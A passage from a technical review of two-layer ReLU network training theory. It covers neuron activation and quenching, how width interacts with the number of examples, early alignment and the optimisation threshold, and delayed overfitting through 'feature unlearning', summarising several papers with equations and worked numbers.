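where $f_A$ is the active group's contribution. The background input weights then drift at a speed proportional to $a_j^*$.

On a plateau, the active neurons can barely reduce the remaining error any further. The background neurons drift very slowly. If one happens to turn towards the remaining error, the least-squares solution gives it a larger output weight, which makes it turn faster. This feedback is too weak to notice for a long time, and then the neuron quickly joins the active group. As the active neurons fit more of the target, less is left for the background neurons to fit, and their output weights shrink.

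The effective dynamics matched the full simulation except around the moments when a new neuron activated, because a neuron in transition belongs to neither group.

Initialization partly determines which neurons activate. If the first phase continued forever, it would end at the best random feature solution for the starting input weights. In the circle run, the neurons that later activated were roughly those with large output weights in that solution. This makes sense because a large output weight lets a neuron's input weights move.

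Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the same picture into an algorithm that predicts the size and timing of each drop. It assumes that both layers start very small. Call $\rho$ the size of a dormant neuron, counting both its input and output weights, and let $U$ be its utility, the average product of the neuron's output (rescaled to $\rho=1$) and the remaining error. For common activation functions, $\rho$ grows as

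$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=2U\rho .$$

With $U$ fixed, $\rho$ grows exponentially. A neuron that starts at $\rho=0.001$ must grow a thousandfold to reach its final size. Its effect on the output is proportional to $\rho^2$, so halfway through the time this takes, the effect is 0.1% of its final size, and nine-tenths of the way through it is only 25%. Nearly all of the drop in the loss therefore happens near the end.

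The first dormant neuron to reach full size becomes active. All the active neurons then settle into a new optimum together, and the process repeats with the new remaining error. The predicted drops matched experiments on several architectures. The match has been proved only for one simple linear model, and it is still unknown whether gradient flow in general converges to this sequence as the starting weights shrink. These dormant neurons differ from the quenched neurons in Ma and colleagues' runs, which have tiny output weights but input weights of length about 1.

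In *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) study a case closer to the 2020 experiments, where the output weights train $1/\varepsilon$ times faster than the input weights. They assume infinite data, infinitely many neurons and a single-index target, and split the target's unknown function into constant, linear, quadratic and higher parts. They prove that the network learns the constant part in a time of order $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and the linear part in a time of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. They also analyse the start of the quadratic part, which comes on a time scale of at least $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and the coefficients in their simulations, these times are about 0.00009 for the constant part, 0.0035 for the linear and 0.03 for the quadratic.

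In the simulations, a small fraction of the neurons then grew sharply to fit the quadratic part, while the rest adjusted so that the network kept the parts it had already learned. Equations that leave out the learned parts, as an earlier conjecture did, predict this growth much too early. This supports the idea that most neurons keep adjusting while a few grow sharply.

The steps are sharpest when a few neurons can fit the target. For a target made of 40 random neurons, networks of 50 and 100 neurons ended with close to 40 active ones, but the neurons activated more continuously and the steps were much less visible. Ma and colleagues also tried a target that needs very many neurons, the average of $\max(b\cdot x,0)$ over all unit directions $b$ in the first 50 of 100 coordinates. The two phases and some quenching remained, but the neurons did not divide into active and background groups.

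### Four widths for 200 examples

Two values of the width $m$ matter when the training set has $n$ examples. A random feature model has $m$ trainable weights, so it can generally fit any $n$ labels once $m$ reaches $n$. The full network has $m(d+1)$ weights, which equals the number of examples at $m=n/(d+1)$. With $n=200$ and $d=20$, these widths are 200 and about 9.5.

The four runs below all used 200 examples. The fourth column comes from a formula given earlier. For random feature models with fewer features than examples and no label noise, the final training error is $(1-m/n)^2$ times the final test error.

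| Neurons $m$ | Input dimension $d$ | Trainable weights | Random feature model: training error ÷ test error | What the full network did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 189 | 0.91 | two phases, sparse solution |
| 30 | 19 | 600 | 0.72 | clear activation, test error kept falling |
| 150 | 19 | 3,000 | 0.06 | no clear activation, test error soon flat |
| 2,000 | 20 | 42,000 | 0 | same as random features throughout |

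In the widest network, the training error fell exponentially to zero, and the test error soon levelled off. The network stayed close to the random feature model for the whole run, as a theorem for very wide networks guarantees. It was again in the lazy regime, because the fit is spread across 2,000 neurons and no output weight grows large enough to move its neuron's input weights much.

Ma and colleagues write that a width of $0.5n^2$ was enough for this behaviour, but their network had 2,000 neurons, which is $0.05n^2$. A width of $0.5n^2$ would be 20,000 neurons.

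With 9 neurons, the network behaved much as it does on infinite data. It first followed random features, then quenched most of its neurons, though more slowly, and ended with a sparse solution. The circle target gave a similar result with $m=50$, $n=500$ and $d=5$ (300 weights for 500 examples). The neurons still split roughly into active and background groups, but the activations were smoother and the steps less pronounced than with infinite data.

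The two middle networks, with 30 and 150 neurons, both have more weights than examples. The test error of the 30-neuron network improved substantially after the network left the random feature curve, while that of the 150-neuron network levelled off soon after it left the curve. The same contrast appeared when the numbers of examples and neurons were doubled, to 400 examples with 60 and 300 neurons.

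The fourth column of the table suggests why. Gradient descent follows the gradient of the training error only. With 30 neurons, the training error after the random feature phase is still most of the test error, so there is a strong gradient left to activate a neuron. With 150 neurons, it is only about 6% of the test error, and with 2,000 it is zero. With infinite data, the training error equals the test error at any width, so whatever the first phase misses can still be learned in the second. Ma and colleagues don't give this explanation, but their runs fit it well.

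They also mapped which behaviour occurs at which $m$ and $n$, based on whether the test error kept decreasing after its initial fast drop, or stayed flat or rose. They call this criterion subjective. It is less clear near the boundary, where they could not rule out a third kind of behaviour. The map therefore shows only approximately where the change happens, at $m$ roughly between $n/(d+1)$ and $n$.

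How wide a network must be to behave like an infinitely wide one also depends on the number of examples. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) took networks that match an infinitely wide one on small training sets and added examples. For polynomial targets, a network with $m$ neurons could stop matching at only about $\sqrt m$ examples, or 100 examples for 10,000 neurons. Past that point the finite network did worse than the infinite one, because its random starting weights began to matter. In the single-neuron experiments, by contrast, departing from wide-network behaviour produced the good test error. Whether the departure helps or hurts depends on whether a few well-aimed neurons can fit the target well.

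### Activation on a finite training set

Proofs of one-by-one activation on finite data now exist, for a special kind of input. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, assume that the training inputs are all perpendicular to each other and that both layers start very small. While a neuron is small, its length grows exponentially at the rate

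$$\Bigl|\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}y_i\,x_i\Bigr|,$$

where $S$ is the set of examples that the network hasn't fitted yet, on which the neuron is active, and whose labels have the same sign as the neuron's output weight.

Suppose there are 64 examples with inputs of length 1, half labeled $+1$ and half $-1$. A neuron with a positive output weight is active on about 16 of the 32 positive examples, so it grows at a rate of $\sqrt{16}/64$, or about 0.06. A neuron active on 20 of them grows at a rate of about 0.07. This neuron reaches full size first, and the loss drops suddenly as it fits all 20 examples. After that it never changes again. The remaining neurons grow more slowly because they have fewer examples left to fit.

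Since each neuron fits about half of the remaining examples, the number of neurons needed grows only as $\log n$, and the theorem holds with high probability from widths of order $\log n$. In a test with six neurons and 64 examples in 64 dimensions, the loss dropped at the times calculated from the theory without running any training. However, the theorem's requirement that inputs be perpendicular is a severe restriction, because it limits $n$ to at most $d$. The 2020 runs had at least ten examples per dimension, so fitting one example always affected others.

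The number of examples also limits how many neurons can learn a useful feature. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* studies the target with ranked features discussed under scaling laws, and finds that the features become learnable one after another as $n$ grows. Even the best possible method learns nothing about a feature's direction until $n$ reaches that feature's threshold, where it abruptly learns a good deal. With 200 input dimensions, 40,000 examples and 100 features whose output weights fall as $1/i$, about $\sqrt{n/d}\approx14$ features are above threshold, ignoring constants. Trained networks with fewer neurons than the target beat one with all 100, because the extra neurons had no learnable feature to fit and overfitted instead. The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from physics, and simulations agree with it.

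### Test error and path norm against width

To compare solutions with many small neurons and solutions with a few large ones, Ma and colleagues use the path norm,

$$\sum_{j=1}^m |a_j|\,\|w_j\|_1,$$

where $\|w_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the input weights. For networks whose path norm stays below a fixed bound, the largest possible gap between training and test error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. The single-neuron target itself has a path norm of 1. A neuron of the same length in a random direction in 10 dimensions has a path norm of about 2.5, and a solution in which many such neurons partly cancel has a larger one still.

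They then trained networks of many widths $m$ on $n=100$ examples in $d=10$ dimensions, stopping when the training error fell below $10^{-5}$. For both of the targets they tried, test error rose sharply between $m=n/(d+1)\approx9$ and $m=n=100$. It peaked around $m=100$, then approached the error of the random feature model as the width increased further. The path norm also rose sharply between 9 and 100 neurons and peaked around $m=100$.

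E and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 examples in 20 dimensions, averaging over several independent runs, and again saw the test error and path norm rise together between the two widths. The path norm therefore tracks how well a solution generalises, at least on these targets. This doesn't show that a large path norm causes the error, since a network that merely imitates random features would have both. Similarly, Town and colleagues prove that, for perpendicular inputs, their networks, which activate neurons one at a time, end with a squared weight length of order $\sqrt n$, within a constant factor of the smallest that fits the data.

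The peak's position is surprising because one would expect it at $m=n/(d+1)$, where the network has just enough weights to fit the examples. An earlier experiment by Belkin and colleagues did find a peak there, and Ma and colleagues suspect that its special training method was responsible. But Advani and colleagues also found the worst overtraining at that point when they trained both layers in the usual way. Their labels were noisy, which probably matters more than the training method. With noiseless labels from a one-neuron target, a network of nine neurons can fit the training set by finding the true function.

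The peak at $m=n$ comes from the random feature model, where very small eigenvalues cause it, as they do at $n=d$ in linear regression. E and colleagues argue that the full network inherits the peak because it follows the random feature model early in training. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because their experiment on handwritten digits with $n=500$ shows that the random feature model's peak becomes visible only after very long training, when the input weights of the full network have had time to move.

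### Dimension and the choice of width

Ma and colleagues also measured how test error falls with the number of examples $n$ when the width grows along with $n$. They say a method suffers from the curse of dimensionality if the error falls as a power of $n$ that clearly depends on the dimension $d$. In the worst case, the number of examples needed then grows exponentially with $d$. The error seemed to fall at the same rate in every dimension when the width was proportional to $n/(d+1)$, but it seemed to fall more slowly in higher dimensions when the width was proportional to $n$.

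This fits the account of activation. A few neurons that turn towards the target only need to find one direction, however many irrelevant coordinates there are, while fixed random neurons must cover the whole space, where the number of quadratic terms alone grows as $d^2$. The experiments cover only a few values of $d$, so they show a trend but can't establish a rate, and both findings are tentative.

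### The same network with the mean-field factor

The results above use the plain sum. Ma and colleagues repeated the single-neuron experiment on infinite data with the factor $1/m$ in front of the sum, again with $m=200$ and $d=100$. There was no quenching, and almost all neurons moved a long way and contributed to the final output.

The two networks look like different models, but they differ only in how they start. Since $\max(cz,0)=c\max(z,0)$ for positive $c$,

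$$\frac1m\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)=\sum_j\frac{a_j}{\sqrt m}\,\sigma\Bigl(\frac{w_j}{\sqrt m}\cdot x\Bigr).$$

A mean-field network is equivalent to a plain network whose weights in both layers start $\sqrt m$ times smaller, up to a rescaling of time. A neuron's input weight vector $w_j$ turns at a speed proportional to $a_j/|w_j|$, where $a_j$ is its output weight. In the plain network this ratio starts at or near zero, so the neurons barely turn at first while the output weights fit what they can. In the mean-field network the ratio starts at around 1 for every neuron, so they all turn from the start.

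On finite data, the mean-field network's test error changed smoothly with width and barely rose even for very wide networks. E and colleagues mapped test error over the number of neurons $m$ and the number of examples $n$, with input dimension $d=20$. The plain network's error changed clearly between $n/(d+1)$ and $n$ neurons, while the mean-field network's hardly changed there. Ma and colleagues call mean-field training more stable, though not always better.

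They ran mean-field networks with $m=3n$ in 10, 40 and 100 dimensions, and write that these networks seem to suffer from the curse of dimensionality when $m$ is comparable to $n$, while plain networks do not. This contradicts their earlier finding about plain networks of that width. A missing "not" would make the two passages agree, but the result is hard to rely on as it stands.

*Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) varies the starting size more systematically. If both layers start with weights of ordinary size and the output is divided by $m^\gamma$, the lazy regime is $\gamma=0.5$ and the mean-field regime is $\gamma=1$. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the input weights of a very wide network move many times their starting size, and the active neurons gather in a few directions. Luo and colleagues call this the condensed regime.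 In a test with 1,000 neurons and four training points, the weights hardly changed at $\gamma=0.5$, while at $\gamma=1.75$ the active neurons gathered at a few angles.

They describe quenching and activation as closely related to condensation. With a fixed training set and the plain starting weights, activation disappears once the network is wide enough, but in condensation a few directions dominate even at infinite width if the starting weights are small enough.

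### Real data

Ma and colleagues left open how any of this appears on practical datasets. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) answers part of that question by comparing real networks with the fixed-feature kernels that describe them in the lazy regime. In some realistic settings on natural datasets, the networks' test error fell with a clearly better power of $n$ than the kernels' did. Training the kernel's features on a constant number of examples first did not close the gap. The features also kept changing through most of the training run, whereas earlier work had suggested that they settle after a few epochs.

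Networks of practical size can therefore be well outside the regime in which extra width turns a network into a random feature model. But this comparison is between whole networks, so it does not show whether a few neurons activate while the rest fall quiet. The clearest evidence for this split still comes from targets that a few neurons can reproduce. Photographs or text may be more like the target that needed a very large number of neurons, where the neurons changed smoothly and never split into two groups.

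## Can more data stop a wide network from fitting its training set?

The 2,000-neuron network in the last section fitted its 200 training examples exactly. A network of fixed width must eventually fail to do this as we add noisy examples, because it has a limited number of weights. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) shows that the failure can come much sooner, at an "optimisation threshold", a number of examples that depends on the input dimension $d$ but not on the width $m$. Above this threshold, the network still has enough weights to fit the noise, but gradient descent from small starting weights ends near the ordinary least-squares solution, whose test error is close to the best possible.

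### Neurons turn before they grow

The network is again the plain sum with no factor in front, and its activation function, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, is known as ReLU. The weights in both layers start at a random size of about $\lambda/\sqrt m$, with $\lambda$ small. Gradient flow then moves each neuron by

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_j\,D_n(w_j),\qquad \frac{da_j}{dt}=w_j\cdot D_n(w_j),\qquad D_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_{k:\,w\cdot x_k>0}\bigl(y_k-f(x_k)\bigr)\,x_k .$$

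The sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active. At the start, $f$ is almost zero, so $D_n(w)$ depends only on the data and the neuron's direction.

A small neuron takes a long time to grow, about $\ln(1/\lambda)$, but it turns at a speed that does not depend on $\lambda$. For example, a neuron that starts with $a=|w|=0.001$, perpendicular to a constant $D$ of length 0.5, points within 6 degrees of $D$ at $t=6$. By then $a$ and $|w|$ have grown only to 0.01, so the neuron adds about 0.0001 to the output. In Ma and colleagues' plain networks, by contrast, the input weights started at length 1 and the output weights at zero, so the neurons hardly turned at first.

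This first phase is called early alignment. Neurons with positive output weights turn uphill on the function

$$G_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n y_k\,\sigma(w\cdot x_k),\qquad |w|=1,$$

and those with negative output weights turn downhill. The function measures how well a neuron's output matches the labels. The neurons settle at its critical directions, where turning slightly no longer changes $G_n$ to first order. Maennel and colleagues described this phase in 2018 with heuristic arguments for infinitely small starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training Is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove it for starting weights of a definite size, which does not shrink with the width except through the factor $1/\sqrt m$. Their main theorem assumes that $G_n$ has no saddle points.

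Alignment can leave a network unable to fit even three examples. In the 2024 paper's example, the inputs lie near $-1$, 0 and 1 on a line, with labels near 1, 0 and 1. A second input coordinate, roughly constant at 1, lets each neuron shift the point where it switches on. Two neurons could fit these data exactly. But all the neurons that have positive output weights and are active on at least one example turn to the same direction, where they are active on all three. Together they can then produce only a straight line on these points, and the best line is nearly flat at a height of about 2/3. Neurons with negative output weights would only make the fit worse, so they stay small. Training ends with a mean squared error of about 0.2 at any width, even in the infinite-width limit.

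### More examples leave fewer directions

When examples are few, $G_n$ can have a great many critical directions. For perpendicular inputs there are about $2^n$ of them. As $n$ grows, $D_n(w)$ approaches its average over the whole distribution, $D(w)$. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, at the start of training, the largest gap between the two over all directions $w$ is on average at most of order

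$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}\;\mathbb E\,|y\,x|^2}.$$

The critical directions of $G_n$ therefore gather around those of its infinite-data version, and for simple targets there are very few of these.

For a linear target, $y=\beta\cdot x+\varepsilon$, with inputs for which $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, the product $yx$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, apart from the noise. A neuron is active on exactly one input of each such pair, so it receives half of the total, and $D(w)=\tfrac12\Sigma\beta$ for every $w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. On infinite data there are therefore only two critical directions, $\Sigma\beta$ and its opposite. If the inputs are symmetric, a target made of one neuron has only one critical direction. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that any target made of a few neurons has only a few.

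### The $d^3\log d$ theorem

The main theorem covers the linear target with noise. It makes these assumptions:

- The input distribution is symmetric and continuous, has a covariance close to the identity and has no heavy tails. The noise has a finite fourth moment.
- No input is nearly perpendicular to $\beta$: always $|\beta\cdot x|>c\,|x|/\sqrt d$ for some constant $c>0$.
- Each neuron's output weight starts at least twice as large as the length of its input weights, and $\lambda$ is at most of order $1/d$.

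If $n$ exceeds a threshold of order $d^3\log d$, then with high probability gradient flow converges, for any number of neurons, to

$$f(x)=\max(\beta_+\cdot x,0)-\max(-\beta_-\cdot x,0).$$

Here $\beta_+$ is the least-squares fit to the training examples with $\beta\cdot x\ge0$, and $\beta_-$ is the fit to the others. Since $\max(z,0)-\max(-z,0)=z$, the network is almost linear when the two fits agree. Each fit uses about $n/2$ examples, so for noise of variance $s^2$ the excess error is about $2s^2d/n$, twice that of a single least-squares fit to all the data. With $d=5$, $n=5{,}000$ and $s^2=0.09$, the network's excess error is about 0.00018.

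The proof divides training into three phases. In the first, neurons with positive output weights align with $\Sigma\beta$ and the others with $-\Sigma\beta$. All the positive neurons are then active on the same examples, those with $\beta\cdot x\ge0$. In the second phase, each group grows until it reaches the least-squares fit to the examples it is active on. In the third, the network barely changes as it converges.

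Training cannot go on to fit the noise because every neuron in a group receives the same vector $D_n$, which is zero at the least-squares solution. The errors on individual examples are not zero there, but they cancel in the sum that gives $D_n$. To fit one noisy label separately, the network would need a neuron that is active on a different set of examples, and no such neuron remains after alignment.

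The power of $d$ comes from the first phase. The squared length of an input is of order $d$, so the bound on the gap between $D_n$ and $D$ is about $d\sqrt{\log n/n}$. For every training example to fall on the correct side of the aligned neurons, the gap must be smaller than the margin of order $1/\sqrt d$ in the second assumption. The condition $d\sqrt{\log n/n}<1/\sqrt d$ gives $n>d^3\log n$, or roughly $d^3\log d$.

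### Below the threshold

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, groups of neurons can align in enough different directions to fit every label. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, prove that if the dimension $d$ is at least of order $n^2$ for $n$ examples, about $\log n$ neurons are enough for gradient flow to reach zero training error, whether the starting weights are small or large. Random inputs are then nearly perpendicular, which prevents the neurons from all aligning in the same direction.

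The 2025 paper left open how many distinct groups remain at the end of training when the inputs are perpendicular. Boursier and Flammarion conjectured that the number grows with $n$ unless the network is exponentially wide. The later proof by Town and colleagues is consistent with this conjecture, since in their proof the neurons activate one at a time and the network needs about $\log n$ of them.

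Dana and colleagues also looked for the number of examples at which narrow networks stop fitting their training data. With $d=100$ and a number of neurons proportional to $\log n$, training almost always reached zero error with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with 3,100 or more. Networks that fit the data still existed beyond this threshold, but gradient descent failed to find them. The threshold grew linearly with $d$ and sublinearly with the number of neurons. This dependence on $d$ is much weaker than $d^3$, but these networks had few neurons.

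### Experiments with 10,000 neurons

Boursier and Flammarion tested the theorem under looser conditions. They used Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian inputs, which break the margin assumption. They trained a network of 10,000 neurons for 8 million steps, with batches of 32 examples and a step size of 0.01. The noise variance was 0.09. The starting weights were tiny, though the main text gives their variance as $10^{-5}/m$ and the appendix as $10^{-5}/\sqrt m$.

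| Target | Input dimension $d$ | Network stops fitting every label at about | Training and test error both near the noise level at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 2,000 to 3,000 examples | 3,000 examples |
| Linear | 10 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Average of five ReLU neurons | 5 | 2,000 | 17,000 |

At $d=5$ the network has 60,000 weights, or 20 for each of the 3,000 examples, so the change cannot be due to a lack of weights. Below the threshold, the network fitted the noise and had a much higher test error than least squares. Above it, the network's test error was only slightly higher than that of least squares.

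The neurons' directions changed as predicted. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons pointed more than about 26 degrees away from the line of the least-squares solution (an absolute cosine similarity below 0.9). With 5,000 examples, only 9% did. These few neurons still have some effect. With 8,000 examples, the training error ended at about 0.082, so the network had fitted roughly a tenth of the noise, whereas a least-squares fit with five weights would fit less than 0.1% of it.

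Qiao and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2024 for why wide networks fail to fit noisy data. They argued that, for one-dimensional inputs, gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at solutions that fit every label, because those solutions are unstable. To test this, Boursier and Flammarion took the network trained on 8,000 examples and kept training while cutting the step size from 0.01 to about $10^{-8}$. The training error stayed just above 0.0815. Training from scratch with steps ten times smaller also ended near the least-squares solution. Step size is therefore not the main cause in this model. For larger models, Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear which mechanism is at work, or whether both are.

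### Is the cubic power necessary?

Boursier and Flammarion say the strong dependence on $d$ "seems necessary", and that the point where fitting stops scales roughly as $d^3$ in their runs. The table supports this only loosely. Under $d^3$ scaling, doubling $d$ from 5 to 10 would raise each threshold by a factor of 8, but it raises the first by a factor of between 3 and 5 and the second by a factor of about 27. The first threshold therefore implies an exponent below 3 and the second an exponent above 3, and two values of $d$ are too few to settle it.

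Alignment itself needs far fewer examples. In the general result on critical directions, order $d\log d$ examples are enough to bring these directions close to their infinite-data positions. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, study a network with two neurons, a linear target without noise and Gaussian inputs. They prove that gradient descent on a fixed set of order $d$ examples finds the target exactly if the initial weights are small and the two output weights start with opposite signs.

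Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, extend this kind of result to any width. With four or more neurons, infinitely many networks represent the linear target exactly even though their neurons don't all point along it, and training that started at one of these networks would stay there. They prove that training on one example at a time from a small enough initialization still turns every neuron to within a small angle of the target direction or its opposite. For a population error of order $\epsilon$, this takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. In a run with 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples in two dimensions, every neuron was within 0.05 radians of one of these two directions by step 4,340, and the population loss fell below $10^{-6}$ at step 6,440.

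Neither of these results includes label noise, so the network that fits the training set perfectly is also the true function, and fitting does not conflict with generalising. Tsikouras and colleagues' guarantee also holds only up to a finite time. In both results, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so part of the $d^3$ may come from the method of proof, but results without label noise are not enough to tell.

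### Theorems in which wide networks always fit

Other theorems show that wide enough networks reach the global minimum of their loss. Chizat and Bach proved this in 2018 for infinitely wide networks with smooth activation functions, under certain conditions, and Wojtowytsch proved it in 2020 for ReLU networks trained on infinite data. Both proofs require the neurons to cover every direction throughout training, so that some neuron can always reduce the remaining error. Boursier and Flammarion point out that a ReLU network trained on finite data can lose this coverage during alignment, because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron becomes active or inactive on an example. The results agree for infinite data and a linear target, because the global minimum is then the linear function itself, which the least-squares solution approaches as $n$ grows.

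If the starting weights are larger and do not shrink as $1/\sqrt m$, a wide network is in the lazy regime and reaches zero training error once its width is large enough compared with $n$. Boursier and Flammarion did not try to show this in their own model, because a large $n$ would require too many neurons to run.

Initialization can matter too. In the three-point example, the network fits the data if some neurons start unbalanced, with output weights smaller than their input weights, because those output weights can change sign during alignment. Very wide networks with leaky ReLU, a variant that keeps a small slope for negative inputs, also fit the data, because some of their neurons turn too slowly to align. Boursier and Flammarion expect both kinds of network to fail to fit some other datasets, and in one of their experiments, a network with an unbalanced initialization did fail.

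With specially chosen starting weights and biases, a network can fit noisy labels and still approach the best possible population risk as $n$ grows. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) chooses them so that many neurons each affect at most one training point. The network learns the overall function and adds a narrow spike at each noisy label. Boursier and Flammarion's earlier argument that good test error in a fixed dimension could not come from harmless overfitting holds for their starting weights, but not for all starting weights.

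### Other targets and activation functions

The full theorem covers only linear targets, and the experiment with five ReLU neurons suggests that richer targets need more data. Getting stuck may also do more harm with richer targets. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a target of three neurons in two dimensions for which the loss has a local minimum above zero at every network width. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds that extra neurons remove some such minima from the population risk, while others persist and attract gradient flow. More data cannot help a network escape the minima that persist in the population risk.

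When Boursier and Flammarion replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smooth activation function common in language models, a network of 10,000 neurons failed to fit even 500 examples. In theory, smooth activation functions should behave differently from ReLU, since infinitely wide networks then keep covering all directions. Boursier and Flammarion suspect the network failed because GeLU is nearly linear around zero, where the small starting weights place its inputs. Training with the Adam optimiser gave similar results with GeLU.

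With quadratic activations, $\sigma(z)=z^2$, more data stops the network from fitting its training set because the network computes a quadratic form in its $d$ inputs, which has only $d(d+1)/2$ free coefficients however many neurons there are. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds that beyond a certain number of examples the network can no longer fit all the noisy labels, and its test error improves.

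Boursier and Flammarion suggest that their threshold may help explain why diffusion models stop memorising when the training set is large. This explanation calls for caution, because in diffusion experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, more images delayed memorisation in proportion to $n$ without ruling it out. It is also unknown whether alignment can stop a network from fitting in classification, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extending early alignment to networks with more than two layers as widely open.

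## When does overfitting begin, and does a wider network overfit sooner?

Boursier and Flammarion's theorem describes wide networks that never fit their noisy labels, however long they train, but it requires more than about $d^3\log d$ examples. With far fewer, gradient descent usually fits the noise eventually. Montanari and Urbani calculated how long this takes for two-layer networks. They predict that a network learns early and overfits much later, and that this delay grows with the size of the network, provided the training set grows in proportion.

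### The network, the data and the clock

The network's sum is multiplied by $1/m$. Each input weight vector $w_j$ starts in a random direction and always has length 1, and every output weight starts at the same value $a_0$. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a single-index model with hidden direction $u$ and noise of variance $s^2$.

The training set grows with the network so that the ratio $\alpha=n/(md)$, roughly the number of training examples per weight, stays fixed. In most cases, $\alpha$ is 0.3. A network with 100 neurons and 200 input dimensions then has about 20,000 weights and trains on 6,000 examples. With 200 neurons, it trains on 12,000.

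Montanari and Urbani also run gradient flow $n/d$ times faster than the flow used so far:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac nd\,\nabla\hat R_n(\theta).$$

Since $n/d=\alpha m$, the speed-up cancels the factor $1/m$ in the network, so a neuron's speed no longer shrinks as the width grows. One unit of $t$ equals $\alpha m$ units of ordinary gradient flow, or 30 units for the network with 100 neurons.

The error on a training example, $y_i-f(x_i;\theta)$, is a random function of the weights because the example is random. The calculation replaces these functions with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. The population risk stays the same, since an average squared error depends only on those two quantities, but the training error can change. Dynamical mean-field theory then gives equations for the average training curves when $n$ and $d$ are large. All neurons start alike, so the number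 of equations doesn't grow with $m$. Montanari and Urbani solved the equations numerically for increasing widths and worked out what happens as $m$ goes to infinity.

### Learning first, overfitting much later

In one example, the target $\varphi$ is the same function as the activation $\sigma$. Its linear part contributes 0.9 to its mean square, and its cubic part contributes 0.167. The noise has standard deviation $s=0.3$, and the loss is half the squared error. The best possible test error is therefore $s^2/2=0.045$, and a network that always outputs zero has a test error of 0.578.

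Let $a$ be the output weight that all neurons share, starting at 1, and let $v=w_j\cdot u$ be their alignment with the hidden direction, starting at 0. For a very wide network, and for times $t$ of order 1, the theory reduces to two equations:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\alpha\,a(1-v^2)\bigl[h'(v)-a\,v\,h'(v^2)\bigr],\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\alpha\bigl[h(v)-a\,h(v^2)\bigr].$$

The function $h(q)=0.9q+q^3/6$ is the average product of the outputs of two neurons whose directions have dot product $q$. These equations describe training on infinite data, since $\alpha$ only sets the speed. The alignment initially grows at a rate of 0.27 because of the target's linear part. By $t=5$ the test error has fallen to about 0.08. Both $a$ and $v$ then approach 1, the values at which the network equals the target. Training error and test error are the same throughout.

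The later stages depend on $m$:

| Time $t$ | Output weights $a$ | Alignment $v$ | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order 1 | order 1 | rises from 0 towards 1 | falls towards 0.045 | same as training error |
| between 1 and $m$ | grow, but stay well below $\sqrt m$ | starts to fall | slips slowly below the test error | about 0.045 |
| order $m$ and later | order $\sqrt m$ | falls to order $1/\sqrt m$ | falls to 0 | rises to between 0.13 and 0.15 |

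In the middle stage, the output weights drift upwards because the training labels contain noise that the network can fit. Montanari and Urbani calculated the first correction to the infinite-width equations and found that $a$ exceeds its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to $t/m$. At the same time, the alignment falls, in this example by about 0.76 for each unit that $a$ gains. The two changes cancel in $a\,h(v)$, which measures how well the network's output matches the target, so the test error hardly changes.

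If the correction keeps growing at this rate, the infinite-width equations fail when $t$ is of order $m$. In the numerical solutions, the output weights $a$ then grow to order $\sqrt m$ while the alignment $v$ falls, and the product $av$ stays close to 1. The linear part of the network's output is proportional to $av$, and the cubic part to $av^3$. When $a=5$ and $v=0.2$, the linear part is unchanged, but the cubic part is only 0.04 of its former size.

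Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". The network ends with the test error of a kernel method, which here learns only the linear part of the target. This agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' result that a kernel needs about $d^2$ examples to learn even quadratic parts, since $n=\alpha md$ is far smaller than $d^2$ when $d$ is much larger than $m$. The missing cubic part alone raises the test error from 0.045 to 0.128. The network's nonlinear output, which is useless on new inputs, adds as much as about 0.02 more.

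During this last stage the output weights change slowly and everything else adjusts quickly. At any moment, training and test error are close to what they would be if the output weights had been frozen at their current size and training had run to completion. The output weights stop growing near the smallest size at which the network can fit every label. The best time to stop training is therefore the end of the first stage, before this growth begins.

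### Why fitting noise takes large output weights

The network's output is an average of the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by its output weight. So its correlation with random labels is at most the average size of the output weights times the best correlation a single neuron can reach. A neuron has $d$ adjustable input weights, and on $n$ random labels of variance 1 it can reach a correlation of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.18 with 30 examples per dimension.

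To reproduce noise of standard deviation $s$ exactly, the network needs a correlation of $s$ with the standardised noise. Up to a constant factor, the average output weight must therefore be at least

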